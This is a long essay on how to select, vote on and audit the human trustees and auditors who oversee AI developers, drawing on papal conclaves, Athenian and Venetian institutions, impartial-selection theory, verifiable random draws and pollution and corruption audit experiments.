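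Even vote totals can reveal individual votes. If all four of Anthropic's current trustees supported an appointment, publishing the result as 4–0 would show how each had voted. A small body could announce only that a candidate had reached the required majority, and deposit the full count with a court for release after several years. The conclave instead gives its record to the new pope, who has the most to lose if it contains evidence of something improper.

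The oath would also need to let electors of AI stewards report a bribe or a threat to a court at any time, including during the isolation. The cardinals' oath has no such exception. It forbids them to reveal what happened without the pope's permission, so a cardinal who witnessed bribery would need the approval of the man who might have benefited from it.

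## When the selectors are also candidates

Isolation keeps outsiders away from the cardinals, but every pope elected after 1378 was already a cardinal, so an elector may hope to be elected himself. The same conflict of interest arises in any body that picks a leader from among its members, and in a trust whose members vote on one another's renewal. Even members who choose only newcomers have a personal stake, because they are choosing their future colleagues.

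### How a co-opted body drifts

Co-optation protects a body well against outsiders, because a shareholder or minister can't simply appoint a trustee. Sitting members also usually know what the work demands. But nobody outside can correct the members if they choose badly, and small biases build up.

Suppose three of five trustees share one view of AI risk, two hold another, and each is equally likely to leave. If one of the two leaves, the majority has three of the four remaining votes and picks someone who agrees with it. If one of the three leaves, the remaining four are evenly divided. Suppose they compromise by choosing someone who shares the departing trustee's view. The smaller side can then lose seats but never gain them, and it disappears after an average of 7.5 departures (5/2 + 5/1). Anthropic's trust, where sitting trustees choose new ones, has had five departures since 2023, so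 such a change need not take decades.

Nobody has to plan this, because people tend to think well of those they know. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys research on groups whose members judge one another, along with some related cases. It reports that village chiefs were more likely to give food subsidies to their relatives, and that a committee allocating business loans favoured people with social ties to its members. Funders probably have a similar advantage with trustees, who meet them often and may need their money for other work.

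These studies don't follow a self-renewing board over decades, so we can't use them to estimate how fast real boards drift. Venice's ruling families are only a loose parallel, because they inherited their seats.

### When a vote can help the voter

In an example adapted from Olckers and Walsh, three people are choosing one of themselves for a post, and each may nominate any number of the others. A nominates B and C, B nominates C, and C nominates B. B and C have two nominations each, so a coin toss decides. If C withholds her nomination from B, she wins outright, so she can double her chance of getting the post by withholding it even if she thinks B is the better choice.

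People do mark down their rivals. In one company, employees gave lower marks to coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion, and tended to inflate the marks of those who were not. In a laboratory experiment, students prepared letters for posting and then assessed one another's work. When a bonus depended on the assessments, they under-counted other students' letters, but they relied more on underrating the quality, which is harder to disprove than a false count.

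Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call a rule impartial if no member's vote can ever change whether that member wins. Let *x*ᵢ be member *i*'s nomination, *x*₋ᵢ everyone else's nominations, and *f* the rule that turns them into a winner. The rule is impartial if, for every *i*, every *x*₋ᵢ and any two nominations *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ′ that *i* could make,

*f*(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) = *i* if and only if *f*(*x*ᵢ′, *x*₋ᵢ) = *i*.

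A member who cares only about winning then has nothing to gain from lying. But the definition assumes that members have no strong feelings about who wins if they don't, which is often untrue.

### Splitting the electors in two

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proposes an impartial rule that a small organisation could run with paper and a coin. Officials divide the members at random into two groups. Members nominate whomever they like, but officials count only nominations for someone in the other group. If there are two seats, the member with the most counted nominations in each group wins. If there is one seat, a coin toss decides which group supplies the winner. A member's vote affects only the result in the other group, so it can't help her win.

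In an invented example with six members and two seats, the draw puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other.

| Member | Nominates | Nominations received | Received from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | 2 | 2 |
| B | E | 3 | 1 |
| C | B | 0 | 0 |
| D | B, E | 0 | 0 |
| E | A | 3 | 2 |
| F | A | 0 | 0 |

A and E win. B received more nominations than A, but two of her three came from her own group and did not count. There are ten ways to split six people into two groups of three. If alphabetical order breaks ties, B and E, the two most popular members, both win in three of the ten. The winners' combined nominations average 5.1 out of a possible 6. In one split, A, B and E are in the same group, so C wins a seat from the other group even though nobody in it was nominated.

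The guaranteed result is much worse than this average. For a single seat, Alon and colleagues prove that the winner will have, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular member. The bound is a quarter because each nomination has a one-half chance of crossing between the groups, and the most popular member's group has a one-half chance of supplying the winner. With many seats to fill, a version with more groups comes close to the best possible result.

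Alon and colleagues also proved that no impartial rule can guarantee more than a half for one seat, and conjectured that some rule could reach that limit. Fischer and Klimm later found one in *Optimal Impartial Selection*. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) describes the method. Officials put the members in random order and consider them one at a time, keeping a provisional winner. Each new member takes over if she has a higher count, which includes only nominations from members earlier in the order and excludes any cast by the provisional winner.

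### What impartial rules can't do

All these rules must rely on chance. Alon and colleagues prove that for any *n* ≥ 2 members and any number of seats from 1 to *n* − 1, an impartial rule without chance can't guarantee that the winners have at least some fixed share of the nominations that the most popular members received. For every such rule, there is some pattern of votes where it fills every seat with people nobody nominated and leaves out someone who was nominated.

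The proof is short for two people and one seat. If they nominate each other, the rule must pick one of them, say A. Now suppose B withdraws his nomination of A. An impartial rule can't let B's nominations change whether B wins, so B still loses. A therefore wins with no nominations, although B has one. More surprisingly, the general result holds even if everyone but one person gets a seat.

That proof allows members to abstain. Holzman and Moulin reach a similar conclusion when everyone must nominate exactly one other person and there is one winner. No impartial rule can meet both of these conditions:

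- a person whom all the others nominate always wins (positive unanimity);
- a person whom nobody nominates never wins (negative unanimity).

They also prove that if an impartial rule doesn't use chance and looks only at how many nominations each person received, it must choose the same person however people vote. This is a problem for secret ballots, because officials usually mix all the votes together, leaving only the totals. A random split needs just two ballot boxes, one for each group, so it preserves most of the secrecy in a large body.

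One method is to draw a ballot at random and appoint the person it names. This is impartial and fully anonymous, and it never picks someone without support. But a candidate nominated by everyone else loses if her own ballot is drawn, which would happen one time in sixty with sixty electors.

Another option is to let the number of winners vary. In one rule that Olckers and Walsh describe, a runner-up who is one vote behind a sole leader also wins if he voted for that leader. He could have tied by voting for someone else, so the rule gives him a seat whichever way he votes. A trust with a spare seat could use a version that never has more than two winners, but it has to break ties by a fixed order of members, which favours those near the top.

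### Votes for oneself in the conclave

The conclave avoids these impossibility results because a ballot can end without a winner. A candidate needs a fixed number of votes, and if nobody reaches it, the cardinals vote again. If cardinals cannot vote for themselves, none can affect his own total, and a cardinal who takes votes away from a rival does not get himself elected in that ballot. The economist Andrew Mackenzie, who made this analysis, proved that rules of this type, with a threshold above half, are the only ones without chance that are impartial and meet several ordinary standards of fairness. These standards include treating all candidates alike and always electing someone whom everybody else supports.

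In 1621, Gregory XV banned electors from voting for themselves, a rule that was hard to reconcile with secrecy. He therefore had each elector write his own name on the ballot, then fold and seal that part. Officials opened the sealed part only if a candidate had exactly the number of votes he needed, to check that he had not voted for himself.

In 1945 Pius XII removed the signatures from ballots, which made the ban on voting for oneself unenforceable. He also raised the requirement from two thirds to two thirds plus one, so that a winner would have two thirds without his own vote. But a cardinal with exactly two thirds from his colleagues could still elect himself, so the temptation remained. Later popes lowered the requirement, raised it and lowered it again. In the 2025 conclave, where 89 votes were needed, a cardinal with 88 votes from others could have supplied the last one.

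Mackenzie suggests giving every elector an identical pack of cards bearing the electors' names. Each elector openly discards the card with his own name, then secretly votes with one of the others. A trust could do this easily, but it would only make each ballot impartial on its own. A candidate could still withhold his vote from a rival in the hope of winning a later round.

Trustees who vote on one another's renewal have an easier solution. Each can leave the room while the others vote on her seat, and she keeps it if she gets a fixed number of votes. If the trustees decide each renewal separately, no trustee's vote affects her own renewal. But they might still agree to renew one another.

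### Relatives and friends

Venice excluded people who had an obvious reason to favour a candidate. Da Mosto reports in *Doge* (1937) that a law of 1473 barred candidates' relatives from the final college of forty-one and limited each family to one member there. Mowbray and Gollmann date the limit of one per family to the rules of 1268 and say it applied to every college. The law of 1473 may have restored or tightened an older rule that people were ignoring.

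Relatives are easier to identify than friends. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies a group whose members all know which of them deserve a post. Each member wants the post most for themselves, then for a friend, and least for an enemy. If the organisers don't know who is friends with whom, no rule can both make honesty every member's best strategy and always pick someone deserving.

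If the organisers know who is neutral towards whom, they can ask only neutral members about each candidate. A lottery then chooses among the candidates whom every neutral member considers deserving. This works if any two members have at least one colleague who is neutral towards both, but AI safety is a small field, so such colleagues may be hard to find. When organisers split the electors into groups, they can also put known friends in the same group so that their votes for each other don't count.

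Reserving a seat for members of one group may encourage them to undermine one another. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment in which groups of two men and two women competed for two higher payments and reported on one another's work. When at least one payment had to go to a woman, women more often under-reported the other woman's work. If an AI trust reserved a seat for a safety researcher, the safety researchers would have the most to gain from criticising one another.

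### Pacts and shared mistakes

Impartial rules give little protection against two members who agree to support each other. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that prevents such pacts, even between two people, can guarantee hardly any better result than a lottery. With sixty members and one seat, a lottery guarantees that the winner will have, on average, at least one sixtieth as many nominations as the top candidate. No rule that prevents pacts can guarantee more than one fifty-ninth.

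A random split makes pacts less reliable. If officials divide sixty electors into two groups of thirty, two friends land in different groups about half the time, and only then can they help each other. But a ring of ten has members in both groups more than 99.9% of the time. Large blocs also keep their power under Holzman and Moulin's impartial rule, which divides members into districts, because a bloc with a majority in every district can elect anyone it likes.

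A rule that prevents two people from judging each other would stop the simplest exchange of favours. Researchers have proposed such a rule for wine producers who certify one another's work. It wouldn't stop a ring in which A supports B, B supports C and C supports A. Such rings have occurred in academic peer review, and they are difficult to detect. Secret ballots help more, because nobody can be sure the others kept their promises.

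No voting rule can correct a mistake that all the voters share. In one study of aid, residents largely agreed on which of their neighbours were poor, but their rankings reflected long-term circumstances rather than immediate need. Machine-learning researchers might similarly agree that the most accomplished researcher would make the best steward, and underrate someone who is better at standing up to a chief executive.

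### Outside appointers

An outside appointer could correct such a mistake and bring in people the sitting members would never have considered, but may know less about the candidates. Olckers and Walsh note that outside committees may cost more and choose less well than a group's own members, even when those members manipulate the process. Their evidence comes mostly from aid programmes, where neighbours know a lot about one another and no large company is trying to influence the result.

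The larger danger in AI is that people who want to control the stewards will try to influence whoever appoints them. A minister who makes appointments may want a developer to invest in her country, or hope it will hire her later. If one office fills every seat, capturing that office is enough to control the whole body. Dividing the appointments among several outside organizations would reduce this risk, provided they don't depend on the same government or donors.

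Venice let outsiders veto selections but not make them. According to Da Mosto, from 1538 each of the forty-one electors needed a majority in the Great Council, and in 1676 the council refused to confirm Giovanni Sagredo as doge because of fraud in his election. A veto is less attractive to a briber because he can't use it to install a friend. He could still use it to keep a seat empty, which may suit a developer whose overseers have only a narrow majority.

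Outsiders could also give advice that influences the result without deciding it. Cembrano and colleagues study a version of the random-order rule in which an adviser predicts who will have the most support and officials put that person last in the order. Suppose each member makes one nomination and there is one seat. If the prediction is right, the winner is always someone with the most nominations. If it is wrong, the winner still has, on average, at least half as many nominations as the most popular member. Without advice, the guarantee is two thirds. An adviser working for a developer could therefore make the result worse but could not choose the winner. However, a prediction counts as right only if it matches the members' own votes, so even an honest adviser can't use this method to correct a bias the members share.

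## Proving that the draw was fair

Anyone who secretly controls a lottery can decide its result without bribing any electors. Mowbray and Gollmann warn that errors in a randomised election may be harder to detect than errors in an ordinary one. Any name on the list could have come up, so no single result looks wrong.

### The Athenian allotment machine

Athens drew its jurors in front of the men who hoped to serve. Its allotment machine, the kleroterion, was an upright slab with columns of slots for name tickets and a tube on one side for black and white balls. Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution* describes the morning draw.

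Each man dropped his ticket into one of his tribe's ten chests. An attendant shook the chests and a magistrate drew one ticket from each. The man named on each drawn ticket hung up the tickets from that chest in a column. Athens chose these ticket-hangers by lot because a permanent one might have tampered with the results. The magistrate then released the balls one by one. A white ball selected a row of tickets and a black ball rejected it, while a crier called out the names. To select 100 jurors from five columns of 60 tickets, he would have used 20 white balls and 40 black ones.

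Some of this is reconstruction. The treatise mentions dice, but according to *Kleroterion Rekonstruktionsbericht* (2023) they were more likely balls, and each probably decided a whole row rather than a single name. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, dates the surviving stone machines to the 160s BC, long after the treatise, so earlier ones may have looked different.

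The magistrate could rig the machine for a friend if he could control the order in which the balls went in. Balls leave a narrow tube in the order they enter it, and the tickets were already on display when he loaded them, so he could match a chosen ball to his friend's row. The main safeguard was that he had to load the balls while the candidates watched.

### Venice's ballot boy

Venice originally had a nobleman draw the lots in elections for doge. In 1328 the Venetians replaced him with a boy, presumably because they realised a nobleman might cheat. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed in St Mark's Basilica, and the first boy he saw afterwards became the *balotino*, who drew the balls used as lots.

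A boy chosen this way was unlikely to have ties to any candidate. But everyone knew when and where the boy would be chosen, and Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to favour it, perhaps by feeling for marked balls, and sent him out at the right moment. They give no evidence that anyone tried this. They suggest that several nobles should have chosen the meeting place at the last minute, and that nobles should have been able to object to a boy who seemed biased.

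### The 1969 draft lottery

A draw can also be unfair when nobody cheats. On 1 December 1969, US officials drew birthdays from a glass bowl to decide the order in which young men would be called up during the Vietnam War. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) quotes an account of how the draw was prepared, which the official in charge confirmed was basically correct.

Two officials put 366 dates into capsules, one month at a time. They placed January's capsules in a box, mixed in February's, and continued this way through December. January's capsules were therefore mixed 11 times and December's only once. The officials shook the box, carried it up and down three flights of stairs and emptied it into the bowl, but nobody stirred the capsules there. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

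About two weeks later, *M.I.T. Students Claim Poor Shuffling Brought Unfair Order to Draft Lottery* (1969) reported that 13 of the first 48 dates drawn fell in November or December and only three in January or February. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) describes a simple test that confirms the bias by dividing both the year and the draw in half.

| Birthdays | Drawn in the first half | Drawn in the second half |
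|---|---|---|
| First 183 days of the year | 74 | 109 |
| Last 183 days of the year | 109 | 74 |

In a fair draw, each of these four numbers should be close to 91.5. The chi-square test squares each number's difference from 91.5, divides it by 91.5 and adds up the results. Here that gives 4 × 17.5² / 91.5, or about 13.4. A fair draw would produce a figure this large less than once in 2,000 draws. The way the officials filled the box is equally strong evidence, because it explains why the late months would have stayed together near the top.

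The government redesigned the next draw, held in July 1970, with advice from the statistician John Tukey. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) recounts that officials put dates in one drum and numbers in another, loaded both in an order taken from random tables, and turned the drums for an hour before drawing. Starr's test detects no bias in the result.

Tukey argued that people can't tell from a single result whether a draw was random and have to examine the process. This is especially true of small panels. Suppose half the people on a list favour a developer, and a faulty draw gives them a 60% chance of filling each place, roughly the bias towards late birthdays in the 1969 draft lottery. Their chance of a majority on a panel of nine rises from 50% to 73%. Someone who saw only the results would need about 22 panels to have a good chance of noticing.

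### Combining several people's numbers

Tukey had a remedy for two people who distrust each other's coins. Each tosses their own coin, and the result depends on whether the two match. If one coin has two heads, a fair toss of the other still gives even odds.

In *Lest We Forget*, Hanley (2020) counts the draws of 1940 and 1969 as the two problematic ones among 13 US draft lotteries. Officials mixed the capsules badly in both years, but in 1940 local boards had already shuffled their registrants' cards before numbering them, so the overall selection was still random.

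People can do the same with numbers, as long as nobody sees the others' numbers before choosing their own. They can ensure this with a commitment, which uses a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a short code that anyone with the text can recompute, but nobody can feasibly turn back into the text.

1. Each participant chooses a secret number and adds a long string of random characters.
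2. Each publishes the hash of her number and string, which commits her to that number.
3. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers and strings, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
4. The participants add up the numbers and use the total to make the selection.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want to choose one name from a list of 480. They each pick a number from 0 to 479, add the three numbers, subtract 480 until the result is below 480, and then add one. They reveal 312, 95 and 401, which total 808. Subtracting 480 leaves 328, so they choose name 329. If even one of them picked at random and kept that number secret until the reveal, every name had an equal chance. Without the random strings, anyone could hash all 480 possible numbers and see which one matched Carla's commitment.

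Carla can still cheat if she reveals her number last. Once she has seen 312 and 95, she knows her number will select name 329. If she dislikes that name, she can claim her computer has failed. The others might then go on without her, which would select name 408 and give her a second chance at a result she likes. Robinson (2018), in *Decentralised Random Number Generation*, calls this the Last Actor Problem.

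Three allies who reveal last can withhold any combination of their numbers, which lets them choose among eight possible results. A bloc with 30% of a large pool has about a 10% chance of getting a majority on a panel of nine in a single draw. That chance rises to about 19% if the bloc can pick the better of two draws, and to about 57% if it can pick the best of eight.

One response, discussed in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019), is to make participants pay a deposit that they lose if they refuse to reveal their numbers. But a large AI developer could easily afford to lose a deposit. In *Commit-Reveal²*, Lee and Gee (2025) propose randomising the order in which people reveal their numbers, so that a cheat can't count on going last, though one could still end up last by chance.

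A threshold scheme prevents the attack by letting the others recover Carla's number without her. Suppose her number is 7 and any two people should be able to recover it. She could draw a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a secret amount, say 3, with each step. She then gives each of three people one height: 10 after one step, 13 after two, or 16 after three. Any two of these heights determine the line and its starting point. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share alone reveals nothing about the secret number. When more than two people must cooperate, they use curves instead of straight lines.

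The designer has to choose how many participants must cooperate to complete the draw. With nine participants and a threshold of five, the draw still works if four refuse. But five conspirators could read the others' numbers early and, if they have not yet committed to their own, pick numbers that produce the result they want. For an AI trust, the nine should include opponents who are unlikely to conspire, such as the developer, one of its critics and a court. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues, 2026) notes that no record of the draw can prove that any participant was honest.

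### Public randomness services

Organisers can instead take their random number from a beacon, a service that publishes new ones at regular intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a trial version that publishes 512 random bits, each a 0 or a 1, every minute. Each release includes a hash of the previous one, so even NIST could not change an old number undetected. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* suggests uses that include choosing officials for financial audits and assigning court cases to judges.

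Hashes show that nobody changed a number after its release, but not that the operator didn't know it beforehand. The University of Colorado's beacon, which *Nature* described in June 2025, deals with this by dividing the work among three parties. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

NIST creates pairs of entangled photons and sends them to two stations 110 metres apart. Each station randomly chooses how to measure its photon, too late for even a signal at the speed of light to reach the other station in time to affect its result. The measurements match in a pattern that results fixed in advance could not produce. The university publishes beforehand how it will analyse the data, and it must commit to the data before an independent network, drand, releases a number. It then uses that number to turn the measurements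 into 512 nearly perfect random bits.

The parties also include hashes of one another's records in their own, so anyone who wanted to change one record unnoticed would have to change them all. In its first 40 days, the system succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Users still have to trust that the measuring equipment recorded its results correctly, but no single party controls the output.

The rules for a draw must specify in advance which release to use. An official who could choose afterwards could simply wait for a release that produced the result they wanted. With NIST's beacon, a bloc with 30% of the pool would have a 90% chance of finding, within 22 minutes, a release that gave it a majority on a panel of nine.

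### Drawing nine names from 480

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, chooses ten members of its nominating committee by lot every year. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a method that lets anyone check the draw. The same method could choose nine electors from a list of 480.

The organisers publish a numbered list, allow time for objections and then freeze it. They also publish the exact formula and say which future events will supply the seed, the text from which the formula calculates the result. Eastlake recommends government lotteries, which take place on time and which nobody would rig to influence a committee. He warns against share prices because sources can disagree about them. After a 2009 election in Takoma Park, Maryland, an independent auditor obtained slightly different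 share prices from those used to audit the results.

In Eastlake's invented example, one lottery produces 9319, five horse races produce winners numbered 2, 5, 12, 8 and 10, and a second lottery produces 9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45. Sorting each group and joining them gives the seed:

`9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./`

A computer adds a counter to the seed and hashes it, once for each place on the panel. Each hash is a very large number. The computer divides the first by 480, takes the remainder and adds one to get a position on the list. It then removes that name, divides the second hash by 479, and so on. Eastlake's hashes give this result for a list of 480:

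| Draw | Names left | Remainder | Number on the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 281 | 282 |
| 2 | 479 | 110 | 111 |
| 3 | 478 | 242 | 244 |
| 4 | 477 | 248 | 251 |
| 5 | 476 | 412 | 417 |
| 6 | 475 | 468 | 474 |
| 7 | 474 | 473 | 480 |
| 8 | 473 | 262 | 266 |
| 9 | 472 | 461 | 468 |

In the third draw, a remainder of 242 means position 243, which is number 244 on the original list because number 111 has already been removed. Anyone with the list and the lottery results can repeat the calculation. Eastlake used the hash function MD5, but a new system should use a stronger one, such as SHA-256.

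Nobody should change the list after publication, even to correct it. Deleting one name would make the first divisor 479 and change the first selection from the 282nd name to the 367th of those remaining. An official who could delete a name after seeing the lottery results could try all 480 deletions and choose the one that gave the result he wanted. If someone drawn is ineligible or refuses to serve, the computer skips that person and calculates another hash.

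There are about 3.5 billion billion ways to choose nine people from 480, so the seed needs about 62 random bits to make every panel possible. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 provides about 24 bits, so three such lotteries would be enough. Eastlake considers 40 bits sufficient in practice. He also advises that the last event should supply much of the randomness, because otherwise someone with a little influence over that event could work out which outcome would favour them.

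### What a fair draw leaves open

Verifying a draw doesn't make it fair if the list was rigged, so the Medici could have used Eastlake's method to draw names from their own bags without losing power. Publishing the list before the draw at least lets outsiders check it for a developer's friends.

A fair draw will also sometimes produce a panel that looks suspicious. The organisers should not allow a redraw for that reason, because a faction that could demand one would get a second chance, as Carla did. The published formula should include any limit on how many members can have the same employer.

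A briber could also use the published list to find people to approach, and the published result to identify the nine who were chosen. The organisers could reduce this risk by replacing each name on the list with a hash of the name combined with a random string. Each person would receive their own string, so they could check that they were on the list. After the draw, the public would know only that numbers 282, 111 and so on had been chosen, and officials could isolate those nine people before revealing who they were. Anyone could then check the nine names against the hashes.

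Hiding the names would prevent outsiders from checking the whole list for fake entries or a developer's friends. A court could check it for them in private, but they would have to trust the court, and a leak would give a briber all 480 names. If the electors can be isolated within an hour of the draw, an open list is probably better, because a briber would still have to approach hundreds of people before the draw. Hidden names make more sense when the main danger is threats, since frightening a few people on a public list might persuade many others to withdraw.

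## Checking stewards after they are chosen

A fair draw from an honest list can still select someone who later takes a bribe or gives in to a threat. Athens and Venice both expected this. They kept checking their office-holders after choosing them, and Venice investigated its doges even after they died.

### Vetting and audits in Athens

Every Athenian official, whether chosen by lot or by vote, had to pass a vetting before he took office. Aristotle's treatise gives the questions for the nine archons, who were among the city's senior magistrates. An examiner asked each man who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family's tombs and shrines stood, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and served on campaign. The man had to produce witnesses, and the examiner then asked whether anyone wished to accuse him, but no part of this process tested his ability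 to do the job.

At first, if nobody accused a candidate, a single person cast the only vote, so he could get through by getting rid of his accusers beforehand. The Athenians later closed this gap by requiring all the jurors to vote on every candidate, accused or not.

Besides one-year terms and the ban on holding most posts twice, Athens had many officials serve on boards of ten, with one man from each tribe. A dishonest treasurer therefore had nine colleagues who could report him and who faced audits of their own. The Assembly also voted ten times a year on whether officials were doing their duty. A general who lost that vote went before a court, which could convict him or return him to his command.

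When an official left office, ten auditors drawn by lot examined his accounts and brought them before a court. If the jurors convicted him of embezzlement or bribery, he had to pay ten times the sum involved, so he could expect to profit from stealing only if his chance of conviction was below one in ten. For three days after he passed the audit, anyone could bring a further charge by handing it in writing to an examiner, who sat in public during market hours.

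A man's enemies could use the audit too. In the 460s BC, the young Pericles made his name by prosecuting the general Cimon at Cimon's audit, though the court acquitted him. In 346 BC, Timarchus and Demosthenes accused their rival Aeschines of misconduct at the audit of an embassy to Macedon. Aeschines responded by prosecuting Timarchus for speaking in public after prostituting himself, which the law forbade. Aeschines won, and Timarchus lost his civil rights. The charge against Aeschines did not reach a court until 343, when the jury narrowly acquitted him.

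Some people became professional accusers. Once a year, the Assembly heard complaints against them, at most three against citizens and three against resident foreigners.

Athens also had to limit the power of the bodies that did the checking. The Council once handed Lysimachus to the executioner without a trial in court. Another citizen rescued him, a court acquitted him, and the people took away the Council's power to execute, imprison or fine anyone on its own authority. The treatise supports moving such decisions to larger bodies, because small ones are easier to corrupt. But large bodies can be rash. In 406 BC the Assembly condemned eight generals in a single vote for failing to rescue shipwrecked crews after a naval victory. The Athenians executed the six who had come home, and soon regretted it.

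### The doge's oath and the inquiry after his death

Each new doge swore an oath, the *promissione ducale*, which set out what he could and could not do. Giovanni Florio, in the journal Ateneo Veneto (2025), describes how the Great Council elected five "correctors" after a doge died to propose changes to the oath. The timing was good because there was no sitting doge to resist, and the nobles voting on the changes did not yet know whether they would bind a friend or an enemy. The oath grew over the centuries, reaching 108 pages for Marino Grimani in 1595 and 301 for the last doge in 1789.

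The restrictions Da Mosto lists covered much of what a briber might want. The doge could not accept gifts or own estates abroad, and he could open official letters only when his councillors were present. He could not see ambassadors alone and had to agree his answers to them with the councillors beforehand. His relatives could not accept gifts or paid Church posts. When Francesco Morosini left Venice to command its forces in the 1690s, two councillors went with him.

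A doge served for life, so he never faced an audit on leaving office. In 1501, after the controversial reign of Agostino Barbarigo, Venice created inquisitors to examine each dead doge's conduct and punish any breach of his oath, presumably at his heirs' expense. The same reforms required the living doge to swear an additional oath every year before the Council of Ten, the republic's highest criminal court, and set a fine of 1,000 ducats if he left the lagoon without permission. Barbarigo and his successor, Leonardo Loredan, were both investigated after their deaths.

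Such an inquiry comes too late to stop abuse, and it can deter only a man who cares about his heirs or his reputation. The Venetians found it harder to restrain a living doge. In 1597 the Great Council allowed Grimani to leave the city three or four times a year, but within days of his death it declared that this had been an exception. In 1625 Renier Zeno, one of the heads of the Council of Ten, publicly rebuked Doge Giovanni Corner for breaking his oath to favour his sons and brother-in-law. Two years later, one of those sons led an attack that nearly killed Zeno.

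The Ten could also remove a doge. In 1457 they forced out Francesco Foscari, who was in his eighties and had neglected his duties after his son died in exile. He died within days. His family had powerful enemies, so the removal could easily look like revenge, and the following year Venice passed laws limiting the Ten's power.

Venice stripped the doge of most of his power, though he still presided over every council and could propose laws in any of them. Venetians joked, with some exaggeration, that he was no more than the republic's inn sign. Weakening the office this much would not suit an AI steward. A trustee who could neither elect directors nor stop a release would not be worth bribing, but she could not protect the public either.

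### Changing who pays the auditor

We can't tell from historical records how much these checks changed behaviour, but modern experiments can measure the effect of similar ones. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required many heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will under the White House Accord. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

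Even so, regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the new rules, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

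The next table shows how many readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, were suspiciously close to the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| Factories | Auditors' readings near the limit | Repeat readings near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor, paid from the fund | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

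The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. A few extreme readings at factories under the old system account for part of this reduction, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the factories that did not pay them. A better choice of auditors can't explain that difference, so how auditors are paid and checked must matter in its own right.

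Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the accuracy pay helped. But every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns to audit by public lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town for a week or two to check how officials had spent federal money. The auditors inspected randomly selected projects and needed permission to look at any others. By February 2015 they had audited 1,949 towns, about 270 of them more than once.

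Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns drawn in the same audit lottery. Some had been audited before, and within each state only chance determined which ones. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in previously audited towns than in towns facing their first audit, but no clear difference in mismanagement. Audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring towns if people there could hear about them. In towns with a local AM radio station, corruption fell by 7.5% for each neighbour that had been audited.

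The 8% figure probably understates the programme's full effect, because officials in the other towns also knew that an audit might come. Fear of the law seems to have been the main reason for the reduction. An earlier audit made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction about 20% more likely. In a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, legal consequences account for 72% of the reduction. Unlike the 8%, which comes directly from the lottery, that share depends on the model's assumptions.

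Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that high-level officials stayed in their posts even when an audit had uncovered strong evidence of corruption.

### What this means for AI auditors

The Accord has the same central flaw as Gujarat's old system. Rotating auditors or threatening to disqualify them would probably not be enough, since Gujarat had already tried both. Copying the whole package that worked would be better. A public body could assign the auditors, and developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay the auditors a fee fixed in advance and high enough to cover the work.

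Checking the auditors' results would be harder than in Gujarat. A second engineer can measure a factory's emissions two weeks later, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A second team could rerun some of the tests on a stored copy of the model and check that the first team had reported every result. Checking whether the auditors had chosen the right tests would be much harder, and paying them to agree with the second team on which tests to run would mostly reward them for guessing that team's opinions.

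There will also be far fewer AI audits than factory audits. If inspectors recheck one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 11% chance of never facing a recheck, but one who falsifies three has a 51% chance. Because there are only a few frontier developers, someone should recheck part of every audit. As in Brazil, a lottery could decide which part. Officials could hold the draw after a company submits its safety report, so the company would not know in advance which claims the auditors would examine most closely.

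The Brazilian results also suggest that audits work best when a bad report leads to punishment. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so an audit may have little effect unless a regulator or prosecutor can act on its findings.

### How long should a steward serve?

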